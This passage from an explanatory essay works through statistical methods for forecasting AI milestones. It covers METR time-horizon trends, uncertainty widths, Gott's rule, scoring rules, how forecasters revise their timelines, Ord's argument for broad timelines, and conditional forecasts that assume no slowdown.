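The calculation so far assumes that one of the past trends will continue. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pace nearly doubled, which is a reason to expect faster progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and saw no evidence of major obstacles in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. Halving the 131-day doubling time would cut the wait to about 220 days, but that probably overstates the effect because the March reading already includes some of the acceleration.

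Progress could also slow. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* says that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. If horizons grow threefold a year, they double every 230 days and the wait is about 780 days.

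In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more people or computing power. They roughly estimate that this would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. They add that shortages of power or capital could slow the growth of computing.

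With evidence on both sides, the analyst might leave the median at 440 days and add a log spread of 0.4 for a change of trend. This means being 90% sure that such a change will not shorten or lengthen the wait by more than a factor of about two. The 0.4 is a judgement, but it has some support, because combining it with the spread among the three doubling times gives 0.47, close to the timing error of about 0.5 in the 2025 benchmark forecasts. Adding it raises the total log spread to 0.53 and widens the 90% range to 185 to 1,055 days. An analyst who finds METR's assessment convincing could also move the median earlier.

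This forecast gives a 17% chance that a model had already reached the milestone by early December 2026, but METR's old tasks could not have reliably shown whether one had. METR published its next round of evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. An analyst making a real decision should repeat these steps with the newer measurements.

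### If the planner means real work

Any gap between tests and practice could matter more than everything above if the planner cares about a month of real work, but it is irrelevant if the milestone is a score on METR's tasks. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear goals and automatic scoring, and that AI does worse on messier tasks. METR's human completion times come from people new to the task, who are slower than someone who knows the project. The November evaluations also included tasks that require judgement. In one, AI models designed tests for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful.

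OpenAI has published figures from its own research, reported in the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Its agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. A curve like METR's, fitted to the two recent figures, reaches 50% success at about 2.2 hours, far below the 16 hours that Mythos reached on METR's tasks in the spring. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the practical horizon doubled roughly every five months.

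Both horizons are rough estimates, because each curve has only two data points and the March horizon is shorter than any task in the data. OpenAI also warns that staff may have given the agents different work as the models improved. Success rates vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that runs them.

Starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026, AI needs 6.2 more doublings to reach 167 hours. At 131 days each, that puts the median in January 2029, a year and a half later than the median for the test. Naam argues that the gap between tests and practice is widening, but better tools could narrow it. Adding a log spread of 0.3 for this uncertainty, again a judgement, raises the total to 0.61.

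### If somebody slows it down

Companies or governments could also delay the milestone on purpose. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in late 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on pacing AI development, with proposals for legislation. He also reports that OpenAI suggested a measurement of its models that could help with pacing. Neither proposal includes an estimate of how likely a long pause is.

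Suppose the analyst gives a 30% chance to a two-year pause that begins before the milestone. Unlike the other uncertainties, a pause can only make the date later, and it adds time instead of multiplying it. The new distribution is a weighted average of the original curve (70%) and the same curve moved two years later (30%). Its median is about 3.5 years after March 2026, in the autumn of 2029.

The table lists the steps, with times in years from mid-March 2026.

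| Forecast after adding | Median | 90% range | Log spread | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three doubling times | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0.24 | Measured, but treating them as a 90% range is a judgement |
| Uncertainty in the reading | 1.2 | 0.7 to 2.1 | 0.35 | Measured |
| A change of trend | 1.2 | 0.5 to 2.9 | 0.53 | Judgement |
| The gap between test and practice | 2.8 | 1.0 to 7.7 | 0.61 | Starting point measured at one company, width a judgement |
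| Deliberate pauses | 3.5 | 1.2 to 8.5 | 0.61 | Judgement |

About two-thirds of the variance in the fourth row comes from the two widths the analyst chose by judgement, so more precise measurements of the horizon would do little to narrow the forecast. Allowing for a permanent ban would also require assigning some probability to the milestone never being reached, which these figures leave out.

### An outer bound from near-ignorance

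Another approach is to work out how wide the forecast would be if we had almost no information. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will last using only its age. The rule assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in its total duration.

Suppose we know only that people have worked on human-level AI for 70 years without success. There is a 50% chance that more than half of the total wait is over, so the median remaining wait is another 70 years. There is a 95% chance that more than 5% of the wait is over, which would make the total less than 1,400 years and the remainder less than 1,330. There is also a 95% chance that less than 95% of the wait is over, which would leave at least 3.7 years. The 90% range is therefore 3.7 to 1,330 years. The chance of success within the next n years is n/(70 + n), or 12.5% for ten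 years.

This forecast, which uses only the date the research began, has a log spread of about 1.8. Anyone who follows AI knows more than that date, so few forecasts should be wider. The average of the survey answers about automating every occupation is wider, with a log spread of about 2.0.

Gott's rule ignores how hard the problem seemed at the start. In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy developed a more flexible version, which he called semi-informative priors. The forecaster first chooses p, the chance of success in the first year of effort, perhaps by looking at how often ambitious research goals succeed. After 70 years of failure, the chance of success within the next n years is n/(n + 70 + 1/p − 1). If p is 1/2, the chance of success within ten years is 12.3%, almost the same as Gott's figure. It is 5.6% if p is 1/100 and 2.6% if p is 1/300.

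Forecasters can also count effort instead of years. If research effort has grown by 10% a year for 70 years and continues to do so, the next ten years will contain more effort than the previous 70 combined. Applying Gott's rule to effort raises the chance of reaching the milestone within ten years from 12.5% to 61%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether forecasters count years or effort, and choosing between them requires knowledge, although the rule is meant for someone who knows almost nothing.

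The main objection is that such rules leave out evidence. Gott's rule gives the same 12.5% whether the best AI can barely play draughts or can do a day's programming. It would also be a strange way to forecast the 167-hour milestone, which METR's measurements have been approaching for years. Defenders can reply that the rules provide only a starting point, which the forecaster should update on everything else she knows. This answers the objection if she does update, but updating is the hardest part of the forecast, and the rules don't do it for her.

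Gott's rule is more useful as a small part of a forecast. Suppose the analyst gives 90% weight to the final row of the table and 10% to the rule, in case extending trends is the wrong approach. The median rises only from 3.5 years to 3.8, but the 95% quantile rises from 8.5 years to 70, so even a slight doubt about the method can determine how long the late tail is.

### What a wrong width costs

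The log score, a common way to grade a distribution, is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If the correct forecast is a normal distribution and the analyst states one with the right centre but k times the right width, the expected loss is ln k + 1/(2k²) − ½.

| Stated width compared with the right one | Expected loss in log score |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 6.1 |
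| A third | 2.9 |
| Half | 0.81 |
| The same | 0 |
| Twice | 0.32 |
| Three times | 0.65 |
| Four times | 0.92 |

A loss of 0.32 means that the forecast's density at the outcome was typically 73% of the right forecast's, and a loss of 0.81 means it was 45%. Doubling the width spreads the probability more thinly, which raises the loss by at most 0.69 when the outcome is near the centre and lowers it when the outcome is in the tails. Halving the width lowers the loss by at most 0.69 near the centre but raises it heavily in the tails, where the density falls very fast.

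An analyst who is unsure of the right width should therefore lean towards the wider values. The normal distribution with the best expected score has a variance equal to the average of the possible variances. If the right log spread is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, the best choice is 0.67 rather than their average, 0.6. For the 167-hour milestone, suppose the analyst gives an 80% chance that 0.6 is right and a 20% chance that the judgements in the table were too confident and the right value is 1.2. The best choice is then 0.76, and the 90% range widens from 1.2–8.5 years to about 1–12. The log spread was nearly the same in the earlier estimate of when solar modules would reach a ten-year cost target, which used measured trend errors.

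The log score treats all outcomes alike, but decisions often depend on the probability that a milestone will arrive by one date. Suppose a security programme takes two years to set up, and an official will start it only if the test milestone has at least a 75% chance of arriving by then. With a median of 1.2 years and a log spread of 0.53, the chance is 83%, so the official starts the programme. With a log spread of 1.8 it is 61%, and the official waits. Widening the distribution lowers the probability of arrival by any date after the median towards 50%, which can make an urgent problem look less urgent.

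On the early side, widening has the opposite effect. In the running example, widening the expert's forecast raised the chance of completion within 4 years from 0.8% to 15%. If her narrow range was right, a regulator who relies on the wider one may spend heavily to prepare for an early completion that almost certainly won't happen. Erring wide is reasonable when nobody knows how the forecast will be used, but an analyst who does know should work out how the decision changes across the plausible widths.

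### What revisions reveal

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI yet, but forecasters' revisions provide some evidence of how good their forecasts are. A coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might give later, weighted by how likely she is to give each one. If she gives 10% now and expects to say 20% next year, she should say 20% already. Her revisions may still be large, but she shouldn't expect them to raise or lower her probability on average.

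This also limits how often large revisions should happen. A coherent forecaster who gives an event a 10% probability will at some point raise it to 60% at most one time in six. If she did so more often, her average later probability would exceed 10% even if she fell to zero in all the remaining cases. A forecaster who repeatedly moves from 10% to 60% was probably too sure of herself at 10%.

The rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates. The expert in the running example starts with a median of 8 years and a log spread of 0.29. If the technology has not arrived after 8 years, her median becomes 9.7 years. It moves almost two years later, though she has learned only that the technology has not arrived yet. If her median instead moved steadily earlier, the cause would have to be new information or a mistake in an earlier forecast.

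The best-known case comes from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. In his essay for Forethought, Ord describes a graph on which the site's average forecast of the time until artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. Measured from the date of the first forecast, the expected arrival moved from 50 years away to about 10, a factor of five, or 1.6 on the logarithmic scale. For a forecaster with a log spread of 0.8, that would have been a surprise of two standard deviations, and for anyone with a narrower distribution, a larger one.

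The changes in the Metaculus forecast are not enough to establish exactly how overprecise its users were. The crowd changed over those years, so the forecast may have moved because new members replaced old ones, not because individuals revised their views much. The repeated moves towards earlier dates may also reflect one large surprise about language models. Sarma and colleagues report that several methods moved in the same direction, although individual forecasters occasionally moved to later dates.

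The AI Futures Project's forecasters have revised their timelines both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace people in 99% of remote jobs was once 2027, and he later moved it to a later date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then gave earlier forecasts for the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

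He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and had reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder would have to complete from three years of human work to one. At the new doubling time, the second change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged a deeper problem with this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

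The revision shortened the wait by a factor of only about 1.6, or 0.47 on the logarithmic scale, though it looks large in years. If Kokotajlo's distribution had a log spread of 1, the revision was about half a standard deviation, which is unremarkable.

The November revision is harder to excuse. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. AI reaches this milestone roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. He had given this acceleration a 4% chance. A good forecaster will sometimes see a 4% event happen, but this one suggests that the group's expectations for the next few months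 were too narrow, even though their ranges for distant dates were wide.

Zvi thinks forecasters who made large revisions after METR's report had already made a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for some time, and six weeks before the report, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If the forecasters could have expected METR to confirm this, they should have revised sooner, and their November revisions fail the test. But a company's description of its own progress is weaker evidence than an outside check, so some revision was reasonable.

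### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argues that people should have neither short nor long timelines for transformative AI, but broad ones. His argument has three parts:

1. Intelligent, well-informed people still disagree about when AI will transform the world, although they all respond to new evidence.
2. Anyone with a narrow range has to believe that the people who disagree with her are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly than she is. With equally capable people, that happens half the time.
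3. Many of these people have broad distributions themselves, including some with a reputation for expecting AI soon.

He concludes that when experts continue to disagree, a forecast's distribution should cover most of the range of their views. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. It has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years.

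The AI Futures authors' own ranges support his third point. The table compares the dates by which several 2026 forecasts reach 10% and 90% probability. The superintelligence rows show the forecasts Kokotajlo and Lifland published in January.

| Forecast | 10% | 90% | Log spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of real work, from the steps above | 2027 | 2033 | 0.6 |
| Kokotajlo, AI as good as top experts | 2027 | after 2050 | at least 1.3 |
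| Ord, transformative AI | 2029 | 2126 | 1.4 |
| Lifland, superintelligence | 2028 | 2165 | about 1.6 |
| Kokotajlo, superintelligence | 2027 | 2195 | about 1.8 |
| Gott's rule after 70 years | 2034 | 2656 | 1.7 |

Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI soon, but in ratio terms his range for superintelligence is about as wide as the one from Gott's rule, which assumes ignorance. The two distributions differ in where they are centred. Most of the width of his range comes from the late tail, and even a small chance that progress will stall can produce such a tail. The month-of-work forecast is much narrower, partly because that milestone is closer and better defined, and partly because the forecast does not allow for the method being wrong.

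The second part of Ord's argument is the most open to dispute, because it depends on who counts as an equal. One person who replied to the essay gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five, and said that other experts' opinions hardly changed these numbers. Anyone who takes that position needs a reason to trust their own judgement over that of other experts. Accuracy on short-range benchmark forecasts is a weak reason, because people who expect human-level AI soon have forecast benchmarks about as well as people who expect it late.

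If forecasters have each widened their forecasts to allow for the others' views, someone who combines the published forecasts will count the same disagreement twice. Forecasters could avoid this by publishing their own view separately from the one that defers to others. Widening a forecast to cover the range of expert opinion also doesn't protect against an error that all the experts share.

Readers also objected to Ord's definition of transformative AI. He suggests several signs of it, including half of all people becoming permanently unemployable, and these could occur years apart, so his distribution might be wide partly because he hasn't settled on one event. Ord answered that a precise definition would be easier to check but less useful. Someone who knew when AI would replace 99% of remote jobs would still have to work out how that date relates to the dangers she cares about, and could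 waste a lot of effort on the last 1%.

People disagree more about the practical advice than about the distribution. Ord thinks a book needs five years to have an effect, and he gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within that time, so writing one keeps about 80% of its value. He thinks people who work on making AI go well underrate such slow projects. Critics accept the broad distribution but reply that most of these people should still concentrate on early arrival. Fewer people are working on it, the world will have changed less by then, and they think early arrival is more dangerous. Both sides could agree on every probability and still disagree about what to work on, because that choice also depends on how much good each kind of work does.

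Both sides reject planning for a single year. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later ones. Zvi, who thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, writes that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027 or if it fails when the milestone comes later.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

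The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. A planner usually needs the unconditional probability, which includes the chance that somebody does. For the month-of-work milestone, the steps produced a conditional median of 2.8 years, assuming no pause, and an unconditional median of 3.5 years, assuming a 30% chance of one.

Governments and companies are more likely to slow AI development if progress is alarmingly fast, so a forecast that assumes no slowdown can't be turned into an overall forecast just by multiplying it by the chance of no slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent this. Multiplying 50% by 75% gives 37.5%. But if the chance of a slowdown is 40% when progress is fast enough to reach the milestone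 and 10% when it isn't, the overall chance of a slowdown is still 25%, and the chance that the milestone arrives in time is only 50% × 60%, or 30%.

The forecast itself can affect this chance. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause, or at least slower development, because they expect a superhuman researcher so soon. If governments took their advice and no such researcher arrived in 2027, the conditional forecast could not be scored as right or wrong, because its condition would not have been met. The record of scored forecasts would then cover only the years in which nobody intervened.

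Someone deciding whether to support a slowdown needs the conditional forecast, because it describes what would happen without one. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking for several such forecasts under different policies, since a government can't learn from a single probability what its own actions would change. The unconditional forecast is the one needed for deciding how quickly to train staff or replace old security systems. If only the conditional forecast is published, people making those decisions have to guess how likely a pause is.
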